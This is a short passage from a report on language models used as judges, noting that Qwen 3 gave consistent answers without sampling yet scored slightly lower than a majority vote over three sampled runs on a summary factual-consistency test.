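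They also show that self-agreement differs from accuracy. On a separate test of factual consistency in summaries, they turned off the random sampling that makes a judge's answers vary. Qwen 3 then gave the same answer every time, but its accuracy was 79.2%, slightly below its 79.4% average for single runs with sampling. Taking the majority answer from three runs with sampling raised accuracy to 80.6%.
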